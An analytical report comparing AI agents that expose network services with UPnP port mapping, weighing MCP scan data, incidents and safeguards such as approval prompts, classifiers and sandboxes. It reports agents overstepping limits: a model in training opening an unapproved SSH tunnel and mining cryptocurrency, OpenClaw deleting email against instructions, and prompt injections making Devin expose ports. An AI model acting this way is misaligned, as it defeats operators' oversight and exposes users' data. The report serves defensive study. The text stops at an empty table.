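In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for MCP servers through Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, and found 28,715 candidates. They sent each one the message that an agent uses to start an MCP session and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

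Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. The rest were split almost evenly between OAuth and fixed tokens or keys. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one gave access to more than 5,000 records from a company's customer database, with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and left out authentication by mistake.

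This follow-up makes the 40% figure easier to interpret. Open servers are often developers' experiments, so counting them together with customer databases overstates the typical harm. The researchers do not say how many open servers they examined, so we can't estimate how many others held real data.

Servers with a login also had problems. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. The 119 were the servers the researchers could test from start to finish without manual registration, not a random sample of the 2,428 that used OAuth.

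Padilla scanned for MCP servers four times between 15 and 24 July 2026, using 11 sources that included software registries and records of web certificates. The scans confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla tested 414 of them in detail, and 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. Many of those 380 could still have required a token or key, although Padilla sometimes calls them unauthenticated. Padilla counted servers that required no credentials in only one scan, and found 106 out of 464 (23%).

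*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI services, and that only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, a login that the web server itself imposes. The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone, because a service can also check users in its own software.

The difference between 40.55% in May and 23% in July is not evidence that MCP servers became safer, because the samples were collected differently. Zhou and colleagues started from scanning data, while Padilla relied heavily on registries and hostnames, which may favour servers their operators meant to publish. Both samples are also incomplete, since a Censys search in May returned about 21,000 MCP services.

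Padilla also found 687 tools that appeared to run commands on the server and required no authentication. One server can offer several tools, so fewer than 687 servers may be affected. Padilla identified the tools from their names, descriptions and settings, and sent nothing beyond harmless test commands. If the descriptions were accurate, a stranger could take over the machines running these tools without exploiting a bug.

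Many servers did not stay online for long. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. Padilla attributes this mainly to temporary deployments, such as previews of unfinished websites and servers that exist only for an automated test. Only nine of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical were missing, perhaps because people were using them for real work.

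Some of the missing servers may only have been unreachable during the later scan. The last two scans together confirmed 489 of the 640 servers, so the other 151 appeared only in the first two. The first two scans together recorded at most 212 servers, so at least 71% of those were absent from both later scans. Either MCP servers disappear even faster than the 41.6% suggests, or the scanner often missed servers that were still running. A server that disappears may also return at a new address with the same fault.

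People following a default probably set up most of these servers. MCP's first version required no authentication for remote servers. A March 2025 revision made OAuth the standard method for servers that authenticate over the web, but according to Padilla, the usual way of creating a server still produces one without authentication.

An agent's own deployments would most likely appear among the short-lived servers. If an agent published a service through one of Cloudflare's 60-minute accounts, a scanner might detect it only once. But a developer's afternoon experiment would look the same. Neither study could identify who or what had created a server, so their figures cannot be used to set a useful upper or lower limit on how many of the exposed services agents had set up on their own.

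### The tunnel that ROME opened

One published case links an agent's commands to an opening in a network. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the ROCK & ROLL & IFLOW & DT Joint Team, describes the training of ROME, a model that writes software by running commands. During reinforcement learning, the model attempted tasks in sandboxes, and the training system adjusted the model based on its performance.

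Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to probe the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfigured outbound traffic rule or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. According to the model's logs, it had started the commands that produced the traffic. The model had not been instructed to take these actions and did not need them for any of its tasks.

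In one instance, the model set up a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address. SSH is a common way to control a computer remotely. Rules against inbound connections would not have stopped the tunnel, because the model opened it from inside. The model also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency.

Nobody had approved the tunnel. It is unclear whether it exposed the server to the public internet or only to whoever controlled the computer at the other end. The team does not identify that computer or say whether anyone used the tunnel to get in. It also gives no dates, number of incidents or log extracts. ROME's sandboxes could restrict network access, but the team does not say whether those restrictions were on or, if they were, how the traffic got past them.

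The cause is also uncertain. The team calls the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of training, meaning roughly that the model learned to take such steps because they could serve other goals. But the team does not show that tunnelling or mining ever improved the model's results. The model could instead have followed somebody else's instructions. The team built training tasks from more than 20,000 public code repositories, and a file in one of them could have contained a hidden command. The prompts did not ask for a tunnel, but an instruction in a file would not appear in the prompt, and the logs would still record the model running the commands.

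There is no evidence of such a file, and the team had access to records that outsiders have not seen. Its account is therefore good evidence that a model's commands opened the tunnel, but much weaker evidence of why they did. The team learned of the problem from the cloud company's firewall, not from its own training measurements.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google also acknowledged that their models had entered outside companies' systems during security tests. In those cases, however, the agents connected to other systems and did not open their own to incoming connections.

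### OpenClaw installed without consent

In early 2026, an attacker used one AI agent to spread another. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, used Anthropic's Claude to automatically sort problem reports posted on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and each new report started a Claude session. Krebs on Security, citing an analysis by the security company grith.ai, reports that the attack led to thousands of unwanted installations of the second agent.

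On 28 January, the attacker posted a report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a package from a specific location. The system did not properly check the title for hostile content. The attacker exploited several more weaknesses to get a malicious package into Cline's official update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it.

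The developers had agreed to let Cline act for them, and grith.ai pointed out that Cline had in effect passed that authority to OpenClaw, an agent they "never evaluated, never configured, and never consented to". However, it was the attacker who decided to install OpenClaw, after first gaining access through the agent that read the report.

It is also uncertain whether this counts as an exposure. By default, OpenClaw would have listened only on the computer it was installed on, and Krebs on Security does not report that outsiders could connect to the new copies. The copies would still have been dangerous, because an agent with full access can follow hostile instructions in a message or web page even if it accepts no inbound connections.

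### Sites and data that agents may have exposed

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is the best-known example of an agent building a public service that then leaked data. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, had an OpenClaw agent build the site and said he wrote none of the code. Krebs on Security reported that within a week the site had more than 1.5 million registered agents.

A single misconfiguration at Moltbook, a site where AI agents post, exposed 1.5 million API tokens and 35,000 email addresses, according to a post on the programmers' blogging site DEV Community. The post describes the tokens as keys to users' email and other connected services. They were more likely the tokens that agents used to log in to Moltbook, because the number of tokens matches the number of registered agents. In that case, a stranger could have posted as any agent on the site, but not necessarily read its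 owner's email.

Schlicht wanted the website to be public, so the site was not a self-provisioned exposure. The data leak might have been one, if the agent chose the faulty setting. The agent could also have left a database service's default in place or followed an instruction from Schlicht. The published accounts do not show which of these happened, and the same question remains open for the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found.

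Agents on Moltbook also tell stories about gaining access to things. Cruz quotes one agent's announcement that it could now control its user's phone remotely. The agent said the user had installed the software and connected the phone, so a person had opened that route. Such posts are poor evidence anyway. George Chalhoub, a professor at University College London, told Fortune (2026) that the spectacle of agents talking to one another was "mostly performative" and partly faked.

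In a better-attested case, an agent acted without approval but exposed nothing. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who leads safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote that OpenClaw began deleting her email in bulk after she told it to confirm before acting. Krebs on Security reports that she messaged it to stop, but ended up running to her computer to stop it by hand. Her screenshots do not show why the instruction failed. An owner who relies on a similar instruction to keep an agent from opening ports could have the same problem, and might not notice an open port as quickly as missing email.

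## Where agents resemble UPnP devices and where they differ

The argument that UPnP is a precedent for AI agents has three premises:

1. UPnP did harm because any program or device on a home network could expose a service to the internet without the owner's approval.
2. AI agents are in a similar position inside the networks and accounts where they work.
3. Companies that sell agents gain from convenience, as router and console makers did, while other people bear the cost of exposed services.

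If all three hold, we should expect agents to leave many unmonitored services on the internet, and vendors to be slow to prevent it. No published work appears to compare UPnP with AI agents, so the argument is this report's own.

Other writers have used related history. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) cites Mirai, which hijacked insecure cameras, as a warning to designers of agents that control machines such as vehicles. Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* compares agents to an operating system in which any program could do anything to any file. Microsoft never repaired that design, and spent years moving its customers to a different system. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) comes closest to this report's comparison. It compares MCP with the protocols that run the internet, and its evidence is mostly about how hard it is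 to add security later.

### What caused the harm from UPnP

The largest UPnP figures are weak evidence that requests from local devices did harm, because they measure problems that didn't require a console or camera to request a port mapping. Moore estimated that outsiders could reach about 17 million UPnP control services, and Akamai found suspicious mappings that outsiders had added.

The open control interface and mapping as designed share a cause, because an AddPortMapping request needed neither proof of identity nor the owner's approval. But many routers with the same gap kept their control interfaces closed to the internet, so an outsider could not simply send them a request. The scans give no estimate of the harm from ports that household devices opened for themselves.

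The evidence on those ports comes from individual cases, such as Pinkslipbot's relays and QNAP's storage devices. In most of them the attacker also needed a software flaw or was already on the computer. Local requests contributed to harm in some known cases, but nobody has measured how often, so the premise is true in a weaker form. An argument about agents can be based on that weaker form, but not on the scan totals.

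The comparison holds better for the protocols' original design assumptions. According to a CERT note quoted in Kaspersky's *Filet-o-Firewall*, UPnP's designers assumed a private network "restricted to only authorized users". Similarly, MCP's designers meant it for "simple desktop use", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (2025). Both original designs were defensible, but the settings changed. For MCP, this happened when developers moved servers to public hosting platforms.

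### The agent's position

Like a UPnP device, an agent works inside a boundary and can change what outsiders can reach. Its operator might not approve each change. At the highest of the six autonomy levels that Jha and colleagues describe, people approve only exceptions and the policies that govern the agent. An owner who leaves UPnP on has a similar role, but most routers offer little more than an on-off switch for setting policy.

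Agents and UPnP devices get their authority differently. A new camera can open ports as soon as it joins the home network. *The Agent Escaped. Who Left the Door Open?* (Caimito Agile Life, 2026) argues that an agent can do only what its tools, credentials and network connections allow, and that people supply all of these. In its example, somebody asks an agent to summarize failed backup jobs and gives it a general command tool on a diagnostics machine. A maintenance login on that machine works on an intermediate server, and from there on a private database server. The operator could have given the agent a tool that only fetches logs. People's control over an agent's access is an advantage over UPnP, but the example shows how they can lose it, since nobody decided that a backup assistant should be able to reach the database.

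| | UPnP port mapping | Exposure by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Any program or device on the home network | An agent, usually acting under its operator's account |
| Gatekeeper | The router | Depends on the route: the agent's software, a tunnel company, a hosting platform or a cloud account |
| Authority | A place on the local network | Tools and credentials that people supplied |
| Record | An entry in the router's table, with a label the requester wrote | A session transcript and account logs, where someone keeps them |
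| Lifetime | Often permanent under the 2001 standard; a renewable week at most under the 2010 one | From 60 minutes for an unclaimed Cloudflare deployment to indefinite |

A cloud provider can see which account changed a firewall rule and can suspend that account, but the account doesn't show why the change happened. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the job was read-only, and the second agent pays. The payment service receives a valid credential and correctly identifies the caller, but it can't detect that a stranger's email prompted the request, and neither could a cloud firewall.

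An agent can also read a policy and ask a question, whereas a games console can't take account of a company rule about customer data or check whether its owner still wants port 3074 open. How much this helps depends on the model and the setting. In the controlled tests, written instructions reduced the needless use of powerful tools but didn't end it, and OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's email after she had told it to confirm first. Asking also doesn't help if nobody is there to answer, and many people run agents unattended so that they don't have to answer questions.

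The research design in *Nexus* (2026) would make the router a gatekeeper again, with some of the checks that UPnP lacked. A router running OpenWrt keeps a register of the services that agents offer, publishes them only after a pairing step establishes who owns the router, and checks identity and policy before forwarding a request. However, local policies can approve matching services automatically. An operator who chose that setting might know no more about a particular service than the owner of a UPnP router knows about a particular port.

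### Who gains and who pays

Router makers, console makers and internet providers saved on support calls when port forwarding became automatic. The harm fell on households with exposed devices and on strangers whose websites botnets attacked.

The incentives around agents look similar. An agent that stops to ask permission is less convenient than one that finishes the job. Jamieson O'Reilly, who found exposed OpenClaw panels, told Krebs on Security readers that the economics make widespread adoption inevitable "regardless of the security tradeoffs involved".

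Responsibility has also moved towards users. The MCP specification requires users to understand and consent to all access to their data, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that this leaves safety to users and to the developers who build on the protocol. In a dispute they describe from April 2026, for example, the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits take a launch command from a configuration file and pass it to the operating system unchecked. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes the configuration is trustworthy, so this was not a flaw in MCP, and that the application's developer should add safeguards. UPnP's designers had similarly assumed that the home network was trustworthy.

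Changing MCP would have been difficult by then. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing local MCP server from starting until its developer published a new file describing it. Bucknall and colleagues call this a practical obstacle, and distinguish it from economic obstacles, where each party gains little from a safer protocol until others adopt it too. UPnP's authentication schemes faced both practical and economic obstacles.

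Web encryption was also slow to spread. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's main protocol, became a standard in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted form by default. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the later shift to HTTPS to free certificates, browser warnings and a US government requirement for federal sites. They argue that MCP could build up a similar backlog, but they don't claim to have shown that it already has one.

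The strongest reason to expect a better outcome for agents is that a cloud provider can change a default for every customer at once. In 2013 Thomas Kristensen of the security company Secunia told CIO, in *UPnP flaws expose tens of millions of networked devices to remote attacks*, that many vulnerable devices would probably stay unpatched until their owners replaced them, even if updates existed. *Shared VMs exposed all HTTP ports to share recipients* (2026), a notice from the virtual machine host exe.dev, describes a fault that the company fixed without customers having to install anything. Until 21 February 2026, a customer who shared one port of a machine also gave the recipients access to every port from 3000 to 9999. This was much less serious than exposure to the whole internet, because only logged-in people with whom the customer had shared the machine could use the extra ports. The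 company told the affected customers. Central control had also caused the fault, since every customer who shared a machine exposed the same 7,000 ports.

This difference deserves limited weight. Some internet providers manage their customers' routers and could have turned UPnP off on all of them at once, but many left it on. A company that can change a default may still have little reason to, especially if customers would complain and a competitor would keep the looser setting. Cloud providers also can't update a copy of OpenClaw that someone installed on a rented server and forgot about.

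Two lead maintainers hold final authority over MCP, and Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it easier to impose security from the top. It could also let the maintainers refuse a security measure that did not suit their employers.

### The confused deputy

In some attacks, a stranger gets a trusted program to make the request. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after a story in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

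Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The company let the compiler write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics about its use. Customers could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission to write there rather than the customer's, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

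Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use its own permission to write the statistics and the customer's to write the debugging file, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which permission applied to which file. The code that wrote the debugging file was correct until someone gave the compiler an extra permission for another purpose.

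His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. A customer without access to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

GNUCITIZEN's 2008 attack fits this pattern, with the browser as the deputy. A malicious web page gave the browser its instructions, and the browser had authority because it was on the home network. As in Hardy's story, each part worked as intended. *CVE-2008-1654*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, compares the attack to cross-site request forgery, in which a web page misuses the browser user's access.

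Most of the recorded harm inside homes does not fit the confused deputy pattern. A camera that opens a port to itself is not acting for another party, and neither was Conficker. Both used a right that the standard gave to every program on the network. The router never distinguished between requesters, so it could not confuse one requester's authority with another's.

### When an agent follows a stranger's text

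Agents are much more exposed to this problem because they take instructions in ordinary language and also read text written by strangers. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that a model follows as if its operator had written it. The attack on Cline's users started with a prompt injection in the title of a problem report, and the security company grith.ai called the attack "the supply chain equivalent of confused deputy".

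Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action* (2025), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes a closer match to a UPnP request. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, had a tool that could give any port on its machine a public web address so that users could try out unfinished websites. The tool's description included an instruction to make sure anything the model exposed did not access local back-end services. Rehberger found nothing outside the model that enforced this, and nobody had to approve the exposure.

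He showed that web pages Devin read during a task could lead it to publish the files on its machine. Devin refused at first, which a router would not have done, but complied after he split the steps between two pages, which made the purpose less obvious. He reported the problem to Cognition in April 2025 and had heard nothing about a fix when he published four months later. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes a similar tool, also without human confirmation, in another company's agent. These demonstrations used his own sessions and don't show that anyone has attacked users this way, but they show that two companies had built an agent's version of AddPortMapping that, like the original, didn't require the owner's approval.

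In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that prompt injection has a clean solution, as Hardy's problem did. He compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a name. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model receives everything as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, with no built-in distinction between the operator's request and a stranger's text. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and recommends limiting what a misled model can do.

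According to *Silent Egress* (2026), an agent may be unclear about what its user meant, whereas the deputy in the older cases was unclear about whom it was serving. Suppose a developer tells an agent to follow the setup guide on a web page, and one of its steps is to open a port. The developer has authorized some of the instructions on that page, perhaps including that one. Labeling every sentence with its author would not settle whether the developer authorized opening the port.

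Exposure through a confused deputy doesn't require hidden text. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem more narrowly, as an agent using its own permissions to reach something the requester is not allowed to reach. In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary and gets an answer because the agent can read the personnel database. Similarly, a contractor with no control over a company's firewall might ask the company's agent for access from home, and the agent might change the firewall rule to be helpful. Rehberger's attack on Devin would fall outside this definition because Devin's user was free to open the port, but an operator has to worry about both cases.

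### More routes and longer-lasting authority

An owner who turned off UPnP on the router stopped every device in the house from using it, because all the requests went to that router. An agent's operator has no equivalent switch. Blocking tunnels doesn't stop an agent from using a hosting platform, and a strict cloud firewall doesn't stop it from making a storage folder public. Each route may be controlled by a different party, and some of those parties are companies the operator has never dealt with.

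An agent can also respond to a refusal by trying a different method. A camera that cannot have port 8080 may request 8081, but it won't open an account with a hosting company. In the simulated tests, some models turned to more powerful tools when narrow ones returned temporary errors. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports what it calls Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, which began when a man asked his assistant to book a place in a sold-out fitness class. Neither example shows an agent finding another way to publish a service after being denied a port, but both suggest that an agent might do so where a camera would stop.

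A UPnP mapping gave the requester an open port but no new rights, whereas an agent can create accounts, tokens and permissions that outlast the service it was setting up. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists two risks of this: injected text may lead an agent to acquire wider permissions than its task needs, and a thief may copy a token and use it elsewhere. Closing the original port would not fix either problem. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* summarizes another of Rehberger's findings, a demonstration that text could lead the coding agent Amp to edit its own settings and allow itself new commands. Amp's makers have since fixed the flaw.

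The agent making the request also changes over time. Cameras of the same model and software version behave alike in every house, so a researcher who tests one learns about the rest. Companies replace the AI models behind their agents every few months, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that the weaknesses change with them. An update can make an agent refuse to follow text that it would have followed a month earlier, without any work by the operator. It can also change how the agent handles a request that the operator tested before the update and has not checked since.

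## Safeguards for agents compared with those UPnP had

When a developer asks an agent to show a colleague a draft website, only that colleague needs to see it. The agent could send screenshots or put the draft behind the company's login, but it could also open a tunnel or publish the draft at an address anyone can visit. Most of UPnP's safeguards had to work at the router. An agent's operator can also intervene before a command runs, restrict where the command can connect, limit the cloud account it uses or make visitors log in.

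### Approval prompts

An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person decides whether it may go ahead. UPnP had nothing like this for port mappings. The nearest counterpart is the prompt Chrome added in 2025 for websites that try to contact local devices.

Governments now recommend approval prompts for agents. Security agencies in the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand co-authored the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which advises organisations to require a person's approval where a mistake could have serious consequences. Its examples include network egress (traffic leaving the network), so an agent would have to ask before opening a tunnel. The agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They present this as good practice and report no tests of it.

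Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Codex has an optional automatic reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. According to OpenAI, it approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, and boredom can't explain that rate.

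A controlled experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. But a command that opens a tunnel for a draft website looks far more routine than the ones they approved.

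Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Like owners of routers with UPnP on, these users have agreed in advance to exposures they may never hear about.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. So a developer might think harder about one early question, such as whether anyone on the internet should be able to open the draft, than about whether to approve the fiftieth command. This is only a guess, because people may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security.

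### Automatic reviewers

Claude Code's classifier did much better than the testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so asking a person as well would have raised the total to 943 and left 110 unblocked.

The classifier does less well on real mistakes by agents. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted, and an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. That version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

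In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier could make the same error with the draft website, because "show my colleague" sounds a little like permission to publish.

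In at least one case, a classifier reviewing an agent's actions stopped this kind of exposure. Inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison was not randomised, and people may have kept manual approval for riskier work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

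Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so auto mode's classifier had little to prevent. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative about safeguards, because 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with automatic review. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for all of the improvement. OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

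Jha and colleagues found that most proposed defences for coding agents rely on a model's judgement. An automatic reviewer is one such defence, and it can misread a request much as the agent did.

### Network sandboxes and tunnels

A network sandbox restricts where a command can connect, whatever the agent's reason for running it. Codex starts with network access off. In its cloud version, a setup phase can download software and use secrets such as passwords. According to OpenAI, Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has turned on internet access.

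Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once the user turns it on, commands inside it have no direct route to the network, and the list of sites they may contact starts empty. A program outside the sandbox checks each site's name. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before allowing a new site, and in auto mode the classifier decides, according to Anthropic.

This control over outbound connections matters because a firewall that filters only inbound traffic does not stop a tunnel. Suppose the agent runs a tunnel program on the developer's laptop:

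1. The program connects out to the tunnel company's server. The router allows this, just as it allows a browser to load a web page.
2. The tunnel company gives the draft a public address on its own server.
3. The colleague opens that address, so the request goes to the tunnel company and not to the developer's router.
4. The tunnel company sends the request down the connection that the laptop already has open. To the router, it looks like a reply to the laptop.

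Nobody starts a connection to the router from outside, so its inbound rules never apply. The firewall alerts that exposed ROME's activity were about traffic from the training servers.

UPnP had no close equivalent of a network sandbox, since home routers usually let all outbound connections through. For an agent, turning off outbound access blocks both tunnels and deployments to hosting companies, so it comes closest to the single switch that router owners had for UPnP. Claude Code's sandbox can also keep a test server private. On Linux, other machines can't reach a server that a sandboxed command starts. On a Mac, the user has to change a setting before sandboxed commands can listen for connections.

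The protection weakens as the operator permits more destinations. If the list includes a hosting company, the agent can publish the draft there, because the sandbox checks only the destination, not what the agent does there. Codex's automatic reviewer doesn't prevent this, since OpenAI applies it only to actions that the sandbox would otherwise stop. If Codex users turn on network access without setting up a list of permitted sites, commands have unrestricted outbound access.

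Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands, so a local MCP server that Claude Code starts runs outside it, with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Administrators can make the sandbox compulsory, and Anthropic describes how to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine. Neither company appears to have published how often its sandbox prevents an exposure.

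### Cloud rules above the agent's permissions

A company can set rules that limit what anyone in its cloud accounts may do, including administrators. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls these service control policies, and Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure have their own versions. A service control policy sets an upper limit on permissions without granting any, so an agent with full administrator rights in one account still can't take an action the company has forbidden there.

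Such rules work well with safe defaults. Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access to new storage buckets (containers for files) by default. Someone with the right permissions can remove the block from a bucket, but a company-wide rule can forbid that change. An agent that tried to share the draft by making a bucket public would then get an error, whatever reason it gave.

The closest UPnP equivalent is an internet provider that supplies routers with UPnP turned off. No published study appears to compare cloud customers with and without such rules the way Picón López compared households.

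These rules are strict but have a limited reach. A company's AWS policy has no effect on a tunnel from a laptop or on a temporary Cloudflare account. Blocking public storage doesn't close a port on a rented server, so the company needs a separate rule for firewalls. Service control policies don't restrict the organisation's management account, which is a good reason not to give an agent credentials for it. Most companies also need exceptions for websites that should be public, and an agent working in an account with an exception could publish the draft there.

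### Separate identities and expiring credentials

An agent that uses its operator's login can do whatever the operator can, and the logs may not show which of them acted. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, with only the permissions its task requires. Credentials should expire when the task is complete, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend issuing credentials only when the agent needs them.

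DeviceProtection was the nearest UPnP counterpart, but old games and cameras could not use it. Cloud services already require a credential for nearly every change, so a company can give its agents narrower credentials without breaking the programs those agents use.

An incident at Anthropic shows why permissions meant to be narrow need checking. An employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a role that gave full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode's classifier detected the mismatch. If Claude's own credential had not allowed it to grant such a role, the grant would have failed even if the classifier had missed the mismatch.

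A narrow credential helps less if the agent can find a broader one. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Users can block access to particular files. On Linux, they can also have Claude Code give commands a placeholder instead of the credential and add the real value only to requests to approved sites. The agent can't reveal the credential because it never sees it, but it can still use it on those sites.

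When a UPnP lease expired, the opening it had created closed, whereas the expiry of an agent's credential only prevents further changes. Anything the agent has already published stays up, so an agent with a ten-minute credential could leave the draft website online for years.

A separate identity can also mislead investigators. In an example from the government guidance, an attacker approves payments through a trusted purchasing agent, and the logs look legitimate. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every request instead of once when the agent starts. This would catch the use of a permission withdrawn after the agent started, but not an attacker using one that was still valid.

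### Authentication before a service goes public

Requiring visitors to log in limits who can use an exposed service, but doesn't prevent the exposure. UPnP had no such requirement, and DeviceProtection controlled who could open a port, not who could connect to it afterwards. Rules against default passwords, such as the UK's, are the nearest counterpart.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 version of the MCP standard, makes authorisation "OPTIONAL". Web-based servers that support authorisation "SHOULD" follow the standard's rules, which in technical standards means they need a good reason not to. DeviceProtection had a similar status in UPnP's second gateway standard.

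The rules are firmer for servers that do use authorisation. A server must reject expired tokens and any token that was not issued for it, so a token for one service should not work on another. An agent's software should request only the permissions it needs. If a task later needs more, it can request a new token that combines the old permissions with the new ones. The agent's permissions can therefore grow during a long job, though the user may have to approve the additions.

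The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body to which Anthropic donated MCP, describes the July changes as refinements rather than new authorisation concepts. They may still matter, because many servers implement the existing concepts badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers and found that 96.6% had flaws related to dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with a server without prior arrangement. The July version deprecates this method but keeps it for compatibility with older systems.

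For the draft website, a login from the hosting platform or the developer's company would probably be safer than one the agent wrote itself. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 applications built largely by AI, which found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them. The audit covered flaws of all kinds, so it doesn't show how many of the applications had a faulty login.

A written standard can't stop anyone from running a server that ignores it, but a hosting company could enforce a safeguard by making every new site private until its owner made it public. The colleague would then log in to see the draft, and a stranger who found the address would see only a login page.

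### Inventories, logs, scans and shutdown

The government guidance recommends that organisations keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any that are not in it. This registry would be more reliable than a UPnP router's mapping table.

That would reveal an unknown agent but not an unknown website. To find the draft, the company would also need a list of public addresses showing which agent created each one, who asked for it and when it should be taken down. Stripe's project file provides some of this information for services that an agent sets up through Stripe.

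Logs can show how an exposure happened. The guidance recommends storing them where agents can't write to them and requiring a person's approval before anyone deletes them. Codex can export a record of each tool use that shows whether approval came from a user or a setting. An investigator could then tell whether somebody had agreed to the specific command that opened a tunnel or had only left a general permission on. But the export is off by default, according to OpenAI, so the record will exist only if an operator has already turned it on.

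Outside scanning found open control interfaces on UPnP routers, and a company that scans its own addresses would similarly find an agent's web server on one of its cloud machines. The scan would miss the draft at a tunnel company's address or on a hosting platform the company didn't know about. A daily scan could also miss a site that was online for only an hour.

The Australian Signals Directorate advised organisations in July 2026 to have a way to interrupt or halt their agents. Halting an agent stops it from opening new services but may not close those already open. A tunnel stays open until its program stops, and that program may keep running after the agent stops. A site on a hosting platform stays online. Revoking the agent's credential has the same limitation. Similarly, removing Pinkslipbot could leave its port mappings in place.

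Of these measures, only a time limit on the service itself works when nobody notices the exposure. Cloudflare limits unclaimed deployments to 60 minutes, and UPnP's leases also set a time limit, but the spending limit in Stripe Projects does not.

### What would happen to the draft website

The table assumes that each safeguard is switched on and that the developer never said whether the site could be public.

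| Safeguard | Nearest UPnP counterpart | Effect on needless public access |
|---|---|---|
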